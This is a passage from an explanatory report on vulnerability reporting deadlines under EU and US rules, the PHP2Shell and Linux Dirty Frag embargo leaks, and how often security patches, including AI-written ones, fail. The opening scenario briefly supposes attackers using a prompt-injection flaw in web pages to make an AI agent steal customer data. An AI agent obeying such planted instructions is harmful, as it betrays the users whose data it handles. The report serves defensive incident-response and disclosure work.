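Suppose attackers do find the flaw. The company has its main European office in Ireland, has signed the code of practice, and offers the agent through an installed app that depends on the company's servers. The app matters because the Cyber Resilience Act covers software products and the remote services they need, while a website-only service may fall under other EU rules. At 9:00 on Monday 7 December 2026, a customer sends the company logs of what looks like a real theft.

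| Irish time | Hours elapsed | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | 0 | Writes down the time, stops routine deletion of logs and asks engineers to check the evidence |
| Monday 11:00 | 2 | Confirms the theft, copies the logs and switches off the agent's access to email |
| Monday 15:00 | 6 | Finds victims in Germany and California; lawyers check each law's trigger and look for any danger to life |
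| Monday 17:00 | 8 | Sends the early warning through the EU's reporting platform |
| Tuesday 09:00 | 24 | Last moment for the early warning |
| Wednesday 09:00 | 48 | Has a first count of victims and a draft of the fuller notice |
| Thursday 09:00 | 72 | Last moment for the fuller notice, and normally for telling the data protection authority about stolen personal data |
| Saturday 12 December | Day 5 | Reports to the AI Office if the theft is a serious cybersecurity breach under the code |
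| Monday 21 December | Day 14 | Sends the EU final report |
| Tuesday 22 December | Day 15 | Would owe California a report if the theft were a critical safety incident |
| Wednesday 6 January | Day 30 | Last day to notify affected Californians if the stolen data fall under the state's separate breach law |

The company could argue that it became aware only at 11:00, when it confirmed the theft. That would give it two more hours, but it would have to defend the later start time to a regulator. It is safer to count from the first credible message. The 24 hours also run through weekends, so if the customer had written on a Friday afternoon, the early warning would be due on Saturday afternoon.

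At 11:00, the company should collect evidence before it patches, because a restart can erase whatever the attacker left in memory. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes similar advice for US agencies to collect evidence and then apply critical patches within 2 to 24 hours of a flaw's listing. Copying logs usually takes minutes, though, and the company should not let thefts continue for a day to preserve a perfect record.

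Switching off email access also affects the deadline for the final report. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* summary counts the 14 days from when a "corrective measure" is available, but the law's text also mentions mitigating measures. On a cautious reading, the 14 days began on Monday morning, so the company may have to send its final report before engineers have finished the permanent fix. The report can state that the fix is unfinished. The theft may also count as a severe incident, in which case a second final report would be due a month after Thursday's notice.

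California's AI safety law probably doesn't require the company to report this incident, even though Californians lost their files, because nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. The company should still record its reasoning, since the facts may change. If the attackers had used the agent against hospital systems and more than 50 patients had been seriously injured, California could require a report within 15 days, or a warning within 24 hours if other patients were still in danger. Starting in January, New York would require a report within 72 hours.

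None of the early notices has to include the exact wording of the attack. The company can describe a flaw "in how the agent handles instructions in web pages" and give investigators the wording later if they need it.

### Unpatched flaws in government hands

Early reporting means that governments will hold descriptions of flaws that attackers can still exploit. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls the resulting collection a constantly updated registry of Europe's most dangerous unfixed weaknesses and an "extraordinary target" for attackers. In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts made the same objection in an open letter. They wanted manufacturers to report only after a mitigation was public. They also worried that governments would use the reports for spying, and wanted the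 law to forbid agencies from using them for surveillance or attacks.

Governments have lost such secrets before. In April 2017, thieves published the US National Security Agency's exploit for a flaw in Windows. A month later, the WannaCry worm used it to attack computers around the world, including some in British hospitals. The agency lost a working exploit, whereas an early warning under the EU law may contain little more than a product's name. The 72-hour notice reveals more because it gives the general nature of the flaw.

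The size of the risk depends on how many bodies hold the reports and how long the flaws stay open. If ENISA and 27 national teams all receive every report, and each has an independent 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 25%. The chance of a leak during the week it might take to patch a single flaw is about 0.5%. A leak would be worst if the registry held hundreds of open flaws at once, which is a good reason to patch quickly and to keep technical details out of the first reports.

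A manufacturer files its report with one national team, which normally passes it to teams in other countries where the product is available. The law's main safeguard is that the first team can delay sharing the report for as long as is strictly necessary on cybersecurity grounds, for instance when a fix is close. In the most sensitive cases, ENISA too gets only general information at first. In the example above, limiting the details to two bodies would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 25% to about 2%. However, a team in another country, where the same attack may be under way, does not get the report during the delay.

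The objection is weaker for flaws already under attack, because at least one attacker knows the method and a warning can help response teams find other victims. Waiting for a public mitigation, as the letter proposed, would keep unfixed flaws out of the registry, but if the fix took three months, the authorities might learn of the attacks three months late. The 24-hour rule therefore seems defensible as long as the first notice is vague.

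China's rule is much harder to defend on these grounds because it also covers flaws that attackers may not have found yet. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in attacks by China-based groups using previously unknown flaws. The timing is consistent with this but does not show that the attackers got those flaws from the ministry. The rule also generally bars people who find flaws from publishing them before a patch exists, or from sharing unpublished ones with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

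The American states protect reports mainly by keeping them confidential. California and New York both exempt them from public records laws, and Bot Mutiny complains in the headline of *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) that New York's law keeps them from the public. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help a state that learns of a danger late, but each state that joined would be another place the reports could leak from.

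### What is known about compliance

There is little evidence so far on whether companies report on time. The EU's reporting duty began on 11 September. The reporting platform was not yet available on 3 September (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*) but was running by 14 September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*), so companies had almost no time to practise on it. ENISA's first required report on trends in the notifications is not due until September 2028, and the law's provisions on fines do not apply until December 2027.

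California's reporting duty has applied since January 2026, but the state does not have to start producing anonymized yearly summaries until 1 January 2027. A summary with no incidents would be hard to interpret, because the reporting threshold is so high that it could mean either that every developer complied or that many failed to report. The fine for failing to report, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

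New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. It opened registration for large developers on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The patching record is better documented but not encouraging. Tenable cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's exploited list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. That figure includes many organisations outside CISA's authority, so it doesn't measure how well federal agencies comply. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that CISA's previous directive did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines. CISA was already setting very short deadlines before the new ones became binding. After attackers began exploiting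 critical PHP flaws in October, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported on a Tuesday that agencies had until that Thursday to patch them.

China has shown that it will act against a company that is slow to report a vulnerability to the government. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging library used across the internet, and told the library's maintainers, in line with the norms of coordinated disclosure. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

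## Keeping a flaw secret while many parties prepare

An engineer reported Log4Shell to the library's maintainers, but they could not protect most of its users, because thousands of products from other companies contained the library and each company had to ship its own update. When a fix depends on many parties like this, the maintainers can arrange an embargo, in which the parties learn of the flaw early, prepare in secret and release their updates together. More users then have a fix on the day attackers learn of the flaw. But every party that joins could leak the flaw, and in 2026 embargoes on flaws in PHP and Linux both broke before their planned end.

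### How an embargo works

Maintainers should tell each party about the flaw as late as possible while still leaving that party enough time to do its work. The table gives a sensible order. Most of its PHP examples come from *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), an interview with Dusch, a security engineer who worked on the fixes.

| Party | When to tell it | What it prepares | PHP example |
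|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | Immediately | A fix for every place where the mistake occurs | PHP's security team |
| Other finders of the same flaw | When they report it | Tests of whether the fix stops their version of the attack | OpenAI and the security company Wiz |
| Distributors | When the fix is nearly final | Rebuilt packages, sometimes for old versions too | Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and the official Docker images |
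| Cloud hosts | With the distributors | Updates for the servers they manage | Large hosts that OpenAI and Wiz contacted |
| Services that filter web traffic | Shortly before release | Rules that block the attack on unpatched sites | Cloudflare |
| Authorities | Shortly before release, unless a law requires it sooner | A public alert | CISA, which issued one on release day |

Distributors matter so much here because the PHP project publishes only source code, and most people install a version that someone else built from it.

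The order matters because the risk of a leak grows with the number of parties and the time they hold the secret, as it does with the reports that governments hold. Suppose each party has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking on any given day. If 100 parties hold the secret for 60 days, the chance of at least one leak is about 45%. If five parties hold it for 60 days and the other 95 join for the last five days, the chance falls to about 7%. Real parties are not equally careful, and if one tells a friend, more parties hold the secret than these figures assume.

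Similar arithmetic helps to decide whether a party should join. In the earlier worked example, publishing without a fix caused 180 more in losses than publishing with one. A party that joins for five days adds a 0.05% chance of a leak, or 0.09 in expected loss. If joining lets it halve its users' share of the 20 in losses that remain after a fix, it should join when it serves more than about 0.9% of all users. For a party ten times as likely to leak, the threshold is 9%. A large Linux distributor easily qualifies, but a consultancy that only wants to brief its clients doesn't.

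The parties also need written terms. These should specify at least the hour of release, whom a member may tell, what would end the embargo early, and who decides. The usual tools don't provide such terms. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that a private advisory on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, has no field for an embargo date. OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan from its experience with PHP. Under the plan, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.

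By convention, an embargo ends early if the details become public or attackers start using the flaw. These conditions can be hard to apply, as when members of the PHP embargo disagreed about whether attackers had started using the flaw.

### A PHP fix that stalled for two years

In 2024, PHP had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the auditors' findings, a PHP developer noticed that a request could corrupt data if it ran out of memory at the wrong moment. In theory an attacker might have been able to exploit this, but nobody found a way, and the team had other bugs with obvious consequences. This history comes from *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), by the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that pays several of the language's developers.

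PHP's security team worked on several possible fixes. Each might break existing programs, give attackers a new way to crash servers, or require changes to many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work stopped and restarted over many months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action. That is a little unfair to the developers, who seem to have done a good deal of work, although it did not make users safer.

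The team's caution was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now. Nobody then knew how to use the bug to run code on someone else's server, and nearly every request to a PHP site passes through the part of PHP that needed changing, so a bad fix could have broken a large share of the web. But the team apparently had no deadline for choosing. It has since started moving to majority decisions, and the Foundation says a fix held up by hard trade-offs would now reach its leadership much sooner.

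### Ten weeks of preparation

On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. On 11 August, Calif reported that an attacker could use the memory problem to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August, and OpenAI sent more on 18 September. The release eventually covered two related flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell.

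Calif and OpenAI were searching PHP under the same programme, so their reports on the same day are weak evidence of how soon an outsider would have found the flaw. Wiz's report 13 days later is better evidence because, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Wiz had discovered both flaws independently.

Fixing the problem became the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation. Dusch told Barnes that the same mistake could appear in many places, and that missing one would have meant another release. Three developers paid full time by the Foundation worked on the code day and night. The team also helped prepare fixes for old, unsupported versions of PHP.

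The flaws stayed secret for 71 days from the first reports to the release, within the 90 days most finders allowed at the time. CERT/CC's 45 days would have run out on 25 September, and the 30 days Anthropic will soon allow for serious flaws on 10 September. There is no public evidence of attacks before 17 October, so in this case the extra weeks seem to have been worth the risk.

By the end, nearly 100 vendors were taking part, according to Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member. The release was planned for Thursday 22 October.

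### The leaks

The secret had begun to spread by the previous Friday. Barnes (2026), *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, includes a timeline from Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of Chainguard, which distributes secured builds of open-source software. By his account, one of the original researchers told Chainguard on 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night the company found the flaw itself, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt asking for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. It received the full details on Saturday and helped test the fixes.

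Chainguard's discovery was not quite independent, because the company knew which program to search and that the search would probably succeed. But an attacker who heard a rumour would have known the same two things.

At about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October, the flaws' two CVE identifiers, which the project had reserved eight days earlier, began circulating online. An identifier confirms that a flaw exists without revealing how it works. At least part of the leak seems to have been accidental. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user did not know of any restrictions.

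Calif then made a worse mistake by publishing a video of its exploit working against several targets, which revealed more about the flaws. It deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation says they sped up other people's attempts to write exploits. The Foundation's staff saw several of these attempts appear on Tuesday evening and found none that worked. Dusch told Barnes that several of the exploits shown in social media screenshots worked only against a specially modified installation.

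The Foundation moved the release up by a day, to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday. It said it could not release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it.

### Chainguard's early release

At 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, a little over six hours before the new release time, Chainguard published builds containing the fix. Anyone, customer or not, could download them and compare them with the old version to see what had changed, while nearly every other PHP user was still waiting for a patch.

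Lorenc apologised for the stress this caused PHP's maintainers but defended the decision. He said Chainguard had needed little effort to find the flaw and build an exploit, much about the coming fixes was already public, and other security vendors in the group had confirmed seeing exploits in the wild by Tuesday night. He added that the disclosure guidelines allowed members to release early in that case, and that he had told the group at once.

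Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, replied that nobody had confirmed any exploits. He said that vendors had reported only "people probing, trying to exploit", and that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team. Lorenc and Adermann could both be right about the notice if Lorenc told other vendors but not PHP's developers, though neither says exactly who heard what and when.

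Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that someone is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it. That seems right, but Lorenc's other two reasons deserve more attention than Barnes gives them because they bear on whether the secrecy was still protecting anyone.

A rough calculation shows how much evidence a single distributor would need. Let p be the chance that attackers already have a working exploit, f the share of users whom the early release protects, and q the chance that attackers build an exploit from the released fix in time to use it before everyone else gets a patch. Suppose the official release is six hours away and attackers who start from the fix need three of them. If the harm is proportional to the number of unprotected users and the hours of attack, releasing early reduces it when

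p × f × 6 > (1 − p) × q × (1 − f) × 3

If q is 10%, p has to be above 83% when the distributor serves 1% of users, but only above about 5% when the release protects half of all users. The same evidence can therefore justify a joint release by all the large distributors but not one by a single small distributor.

If the flaw was easy to find, as Lorenc argued, p would be higher and q lower, because attackers who can find it without the fix gain little from seeing the fix. If q were only 1%, a distributor with 1% of users would need p to be above 33%, and probing is weak evidence for a p that high. Chainguard's share of PHP users isn't public. Offering the builds to everyone would have raised it only a little, because few operators can switch to another company's build in a morning.

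### Whether anyone had exploited the flaws

Press reports seemed to contradict the Foundation's statement that it knew of no functional exploit when it released the patches. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, dated the first attacks to 17 October. Both accounts can be true, because attackers can attempt an attack without a working exploit. The table separates attempts from working attacks.

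| Date (UTC) | Who reported it | What they saw | Did an attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon | First attempts | Unknown |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq, a security company | Requests shaped like an exploit | It could not, because the decoys were not exploitable |
| 20 October, evening | Unnamed vendors, according to Lorenc | Exploits in the wild | Adermann says no |
| 21 October, 08:36 | GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning | Its first related scan | No |
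| 23 and 24 October | Dream, a security company | Most of the attacks on 24 firewalls | Yes, according to Dream |
| By 26 October | A researcher running decoy servers | Attacks on deliberately vulnerable machines | Yes |
| 28 October | GreyNoise | Attacks on its own vulnerable decoys | Yes, twice |

The 17 October attempts came before the identifiers leaked. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, adds that mass activity did not begin until shortly after the release. Several companies had the details by the 17th, so some of the early traffic may have been defenders testing their protections. It may also have come from someone who had heard a rumour or found the flaw independently.

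Decoys like those described in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) record what an attacker sends but cannot be broken into, so a working exploit and a broken one may look much the same in their records. Lorenc had some reason to fear that the attempts would work elsewhere, but he had no confirmation that they did, and the guidelines he cited required evidence of exploits in the wild. The group would have avoided part of this dispute if it had agreed in advance whether an unsuccessful attempt counted.

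GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) dates its first related scan to 56 minutes after Chainguard's release. The release may not have prompted the scan, because OffSeq had recorded its first attempt almost ten hours before Chainguard published anything.

### After the release

Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access, according to Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Some sites went offline before the patches came out, when their operators had a warning from the leak but no fix.

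Many systems could not get an official patch. The VirusTotal analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 (15%) ran versions the project no longer supports. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

Even so, successful attacks were rare in the first week, and SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. By 28 October, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts and confirmed two successes, both from the same address. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that it had at least six a day later.

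The most serious report came from Dream, which attributed the attacks on firewalls to a Chinese group. Jones (2026) names the manufacturer in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*. The attackers had found about 19,000 firewalls online and narrowed them down to 240 targets in four countries. They broke into 24, using PHP2Shell together with a Linux flaw that gave them full control. On 22 of these, they only left themselves a way back in. The other two appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the US government, and there the attackers went on to collect account credentials and private keys. Dream could not determine how far they got.

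Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, said attackers had used PHP2Shell to break into a European government agency and had reached password data within two hours. It later withdrew that claim, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). The agency had been attacked and ran a vulnerable PHP application, but Unit 42 could not confirm that the attackers got in through the PHP2Shell flaws.

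In December, Irei asked whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". Attacks stayed rare, and the difficulty of the attack seems to explain this better than the strong reaction to the flaws. The reaction probably explains part of it, since Cloudflare and others were filtering traffic, but hundreds of thousands of machines still ran versions that the official patches did not cover. If the flaws had been easy to exploit, attackers would probably have broken into many of those machines in the first week. Dream found that its attackers had built a custom exploit for one type of firewall, and dozens of experts had said that most attacks would need such tailoring.

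But nobody could have relied on that difficulty on 21 October. Calif had shown an attack working against default settings, and an AI model might have done the tailoring quickly. Attacks may also be undercounted. The Hacker News describes a suspected North Korean campaign that probed 216 selected machines slowly and abandoned any of its own computers that a target blocked, which would make it hard to notice. Going offline for a few hours until the patch arrived was reasonable for a site with sensitive records, but much harder to justify for one with little to steal.

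Two days after the release, PHP's developers advised everyone to keep one feature switched off until the next regular update because of another, less serious problem. In November, the project patched seven critical flaws, one of which remained because an earlier fix had been incomplete.

### What the delay, the leak and the haste each cost

The two-year delay probably created the most risk. Attackers would have had an 11% chance of finding the flaw during that time at RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, and about a 25% chance at the higher rate of 13.5% a year. There is no sign that they did. The flaw dates back to PHP 5.4.0, released in 2012, so attackers could already have found it at any time in the roughly 12 years before the developer noticed it.

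The delay also made the eventual release more dangerous. In 2024, few attackers could have turned a patch into an exploit quickly, and operators would have had months to install the patch. PHP 8.1 still had official support then, so its users would have received the fix in the normal way, but by October 2026 they needed a special one. This comparison relies on hindsight, because in 2024 the team did not know how serious the bug was, and the fix it chose then might have broken things.

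The leak gave distributors one less day to prepare and led people to spend a night trying to build exploits. It may also have caused some of the shutdowns, though many operators would probably have taken their sites offline on release day anyway. So far, nobody has publicly linked a successful attack to the leaked identifiers or Calif's video.

Chainguard's early builds gave attackers access to the fix about six hours before the official release. There is no public evidence that anyone used those hours to break into a system, or that the builds stopped an attack. The lasting damage may be to trust. A project can punish a distributor that breaks an embargo mainly by leaving it out of the next one, but that would also leave the distributor's customers without a patch on release day.

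A rushed final day is unlikely to have caused the incomplete fix, even if that fix was one of the October patches. The developers had ten weeks to work on those patches and lost only one day to the leak.

We may never know whether anyone exploited the flaw before August 2026. A quiet attacker may have left no trace that anyone would connect with it, and many site owners have no logs that go back that far. No one can test how many sites would have stayed online in October without the leak, either.

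### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

The Linux embargo in May 2026 failed much faster. The events leading to it began with Copy Fail, a flaw that became public in late April and let anyone who could run programs on a Linux machine take full control of it. Hyunwoo Kim realised the first fix was insufficient, according to the blogger jefftk, and reported a related problem that became known as Dirty Frag. Another researcher reported the same problem nine hours later.

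A second report within nine hours is strong evidence that a flaw is easy to find. If other people had a 10% chance of finding such a flaw each week, the chance of that would be about 0.6%. At 0.24 reports a day, the rate in Anand's online store example, it would be about 9%, or 15 times as high. The fix for Copy Fail probably explains much of the speed, because it showed everyone which part of Linux to examine just after they had learned how much damage such a flaw could do.

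Kim and the Linux distributors planned a five-day embargo. At a rate of 10% a week, the chance of somebody else finding the flaw in that time would have been 7%. At a rate of 0.24 a day, it would have been 70%. Five days was therefore a sensible plan for an ordinary flaw but a poor one for a flaw that two people had found on the same day. These rates are for people who report flaws, and attackers may be slower or faster.

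The plan was also weak because Kim's fix was already public, as is normal for Linux, whereas PHP's developers kept theirs private until the release. The embargo covered only the fix's significance for security, so anyone who recognised the change as a security fix could reveal the flaw without breaking a promise. The secrecy lasted only hours. No distributor had a patch ready when it ended, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

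### When to end an embargo early

An embargo is useful only while its members know more than attackers do and are using the time to prepare. It should therefore end early if an attack has worked, if an outsider could find the flaw from public information, or if the fix is public. It should also end once the parties that serve most users are ready, even if the agreed date is days away.

An exploit should count as a working attack only if it has succeeded against a real target or an ordinary, unmodified installation. This standard would have excluded the screenshots that Dusch checked and requests to decoys that nobody could break into. But members who wait for such proof may act too late to help the first victims. A high number of attempts is therefore a good reason to make the release earlier, though it doesn't justify one member acting alone.

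Members can test whether the public knows enough to find the flaw by giving a current AI model the project's code and only the information that has leaked. If the model finds the flaw overnight, attackers can probably do the same. Chainguard in effect ran this test on 16 October, when it found a flaw in PHP after only a hint that something was wrong there. A failed search is weaker evidence that the secret is safe, because models often find flaws on a later pass that they missed on the first.

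The table applies these conditions to both cases.

| Condition | PHP, evening of 20 October | PHP, after 07:41 on 21 October | Dirty Frag, once people knew what the fix meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack has worked | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Confirmed within a day |
| The public knows enough to find the flaw | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| The fix is public | No | Yes, in compiled form | Yes, as source code |
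| Most users' suppliers are ready | No | Unclear | No |
| Best response | Move the release forward and publish temporary protections | Release every update that is ready | Warn users at once; distributors release updates as they finish them |

The Foundation was right to move the release forward on 20 October. It could perhaps also have told operators that evening which settings to change. That would have shown attackers where to look, but Calif's video had already revealed a good deal. A stronger criticism is that the Foundation waited until 14:00 the next day instead of releasing whatever was ready that morning, even though it said itself that Chainguard's builds let any attacker study the fix while everyone else waited. It is unclear whether enough distributors had finished by then to make an earlier release possible.

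Continuing the embargo on Dirty Frag would have protected almost nobody. The fix was public and people had explained why it mattered, so further silence would have kept only ordinary operators from learning of the danger.

The maintainers should decide, because they hear from all the parties and one distributor sees only its own part. They should be reachable at any hour in the final week and should promise to answer a request to end the embargo within, say, an hour. A member should release alone only if it has confirmed a working attack and the maintainers have not answered in that time. Chainguard had not confirmed a working attack, and if Adermann is right, it never asked the PHP team.

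## Releasing a fix quickly without breaking things

Ending an embargo early helps users only if the fix they receive works. PHP's developers had to repair one flaw again in November because an earlier fix was incomplete, and many vendors have far less help than those developers had. A vendor in a hurry can lower the risk by releasing the fix in stages. It can limit the damage within hours, block the known attack route within days, and take longer to correct the underlying mistake.

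### Mitigation, narrow patch and root-cause fix

The table applies these steps to the leaking assistant and to the library with the missing length check. The times are rough guesses and vary a lot between products.

| Response | Time | Leaking assistant | Open-source library | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | Hours | Switch off access to stored files | Advise operators to reject files from strangers | Users lose a feature, and the flaw remains |
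| Narrow patch | Days | Block the wording that the researcher reported | Check the length in the function that crashed | Attackers find another route to the same flaw |
| Root-cause fix | Weeks | Make the file store check whose files the model requests | Check the length in every function that copies names | It takes longer, and a larger change can break more |

A mitigation gives developers more time to fix a flaw without revealing much about it. A narrow patch gives them less time, because it shows attackers where to look while other routes may still be open. A narrow patch makes most sense when the mitigation is too disruptive for anyone to tolerate, or when attackers are already using the route the patch closes.

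The first patch for Log4Shell, a vulnerability found in the logging library Log4j in December 2021, was too narrow. Log4j carried out instructions, called lookups, hidden in the text it was recording. An attacker could get a program to log a line that made Log4j fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. According to Checkmarx's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data*, version 2.15.0 limited one type of lookup to the local machine by default. That left a hole in some less common configurations. Apache, the foundation behind Log4j, first described the hole as a way to crash a program, but later rated it critical on its security page because attackers could run code through it.

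Version 2.16.0 went further, removing lookups from log messages and turning off the underlying lookup system by default, according to Debian's *CVE-2021-45046*. Field Effect, a security company, reported that version 2.17.0 fixed a problem in 2.16.0. Version 2.17.1 closed another route to running code, although Apache rated the flaw only moderate because the attacker first needed control of the logging configuration.

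Operators who followed the advice therefore had to update the same library four times. If an organisation had 500 affected systems and each update took an hour, four rounds would take 2,000 hours instead of 500. Apache was still right to release 2.15.0 before it was perfect, since that version protected the default configuration. With hindsight, turning the lookup system off would have made a better first release, because switching off a feature takes much less analysis than deciding which uses of it are safe.

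Other vendors have had similar trouble this year. Petri's *Microsoft Defender Patches Keep Getting Bypassed By New Exploit Variants* describes an exploit that still worked on fully updated Windows machines after Microsoft patched two related flaws.

A hurried patch can also create a flaw. Antiy's *Fragment Amnesia* explains that the Linux fix for Dirty Frag labeled shared memory pages to keep them out of code that handles encrypted network traffic. Within about nine days, Linux had a related flaw called Fragnesia. Hyunwoo Kim concluded that the fix had accidentally created it. The people who published an exploit said instead that every version affected by Dirty Frag was vulnerable to Fragnesia, which would mean the fix had failed to close a route that already existed. Lang asked on a security mailing list which account was correct.

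### How often security patches fail

Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, looked for repeated fixes to the same security flaw in 682 open-source projects. They took 3,094 flaws that had CVEs and links to their fixes, then searched each project's history for other changes that mentioned the same CVE or the earlier fix. For 440 flaws, they found several changes spread over more than a day. They read 50 of these cases, chosen at random. The original fix was incomplete in 26 cases and had introduced a new error in 17, with 4 cases counted in both groups.

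This suggests that, across all the flaws, about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and about 5% caused new errors. Some fixes had both problems, so roughly one in nine had at least one. With only 50 cases, the 95% interval for the incomplete share is about 5% to 9%. The true figures are probably higher, because the search missed any repair whose description didn't mention the earlier fix.

Developers typically took half a year to finish an incomplete fix but only a month to correct one that caused errors. This is presumably because users complain when a feature stops working, but nobody notices a vulnerability that is still open.

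Newer data come from the Linux kernel, where developers usually record which earlier change a fix corrects. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, counted about 8 further fixes per 100 fixes within two years, and the rate barely changed for fixes made between 2018 and 2023. Fixes of 6 to 10 lines needed 5.7 further fixes per 100, compared with 13.8 for fixes of 21 to 40 lines. A root-cause fix is often longer than a narrow patch, so it may need more testing even though it closes more routes of attack.

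In 2026 the number of kernel fixes to code more than six months old tripled, and the share with a record of testing fell. Between April and September that share was 6.9%, down from 11.8% a year earlier. The share with a recorded review fell proportionally less, from 54% to 49%. Developers also test and review without recording it. So far, new security fixes have needed fewer corrections within 90 days, 0.025 per fix compared with 0.044 in 2025. Beale suggests that they may be better or easier fixes, or that people are too busy with old code to notice the mistakes in new code. The second explanation would be bad news, and whether it is true should become clear over the next year or so.

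The danger looks greater when we count how many new flaws came from bad patches. Hurley (2022) quotes the Zero Day Initiative as saying that 10% to 20% of the flaws it bought resulted from faulty or incomplete patches. TechRadar's *Lazy software fixes are creating even more problems for security teams* (2022) reports Project Zero's estimate that fuller patches and better tests could have prevented at least half of the 18 previously unknown flaws that attackers used in the first half of 2022. These shares can be much higher than 7% because a patch shows people where to search, and they can find a flaw there if the patch failed.

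Operators may also struggle to tell when a repair is finished. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) examined 1,646 records of flaws that had several patches, and say it is hard to determine which patch finally removes the flaw. A vendor can spare operators this work by stating in its advisory which version they need and whether it replaces an earlier fix.

### Patches written by AI

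An AI model can propose a patch for a couple of dollars, which appeals to a maintainer with hundreds of open reports. Whether the patch appears to work depends a lot on who checks it and how.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, each with an input that crashed the program. The best agent stopped that crash in 97% of cases, but its success rate fell to 82% when the researchers tried other inputs that triggered the same flaw. Only 59% of its patches also left the program's normal behaviour intact. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 a task added about two percentage points.

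The agents often put a check where the program crashed, even when the mistake was somewhere else. In one case from an earlier set of tests, part of the mruby programming language packed a function's inputs incorrectly, and another part crashed when it tried to read them. An agent added a check just before the crash, which stopped the reported attack, but other functions could still misread the badly packed inputs. The best agent wrote 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed the fuller tests, and 41 of them were incomplete local checks like this one.

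The 59% probably understates how well agents do on ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws that had to be fixed somewhere other than where the program crashed. Stronger models have also come out since. But about 7% of this agent's patches that passed every automatic test still left part of the root cause in place.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested two models on six recent flaws that needed changes in several places, including Copy Fail. Of 6,080 patches, 26% removed the flaw cleanly, 20% removed it but changed something else, and 54% left it open or added a new one. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the models were given correct guidance about the cause and fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong. A vendor who skips root-cause analysis to save time may therefore get a worse patch from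 the model. 1Password acknowledges criticism that its cost limits and default settings made the models perform worse.

*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) reports a similar figure for clean fixes, with 24.8% of patches fully correct. Another 10.3% kept the program working but left it insecure. These are the most dangerous patches in a rush, because they pass the ordinary tests that developers run on every change.

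These results don't show that AI patches fail several times as often as human ones, because the tests counted first drafts, many for difficult flaws, while Li and Paxson counted patches developers had already accepted. People also miss things that models catch. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes an official patch that blocked one forbidden operation but overlooked a closely related one. Some AI-written patches for the original flaw happened to block both. The remaining flaw received its own CVE, and the maintainers patched it in June 2026.

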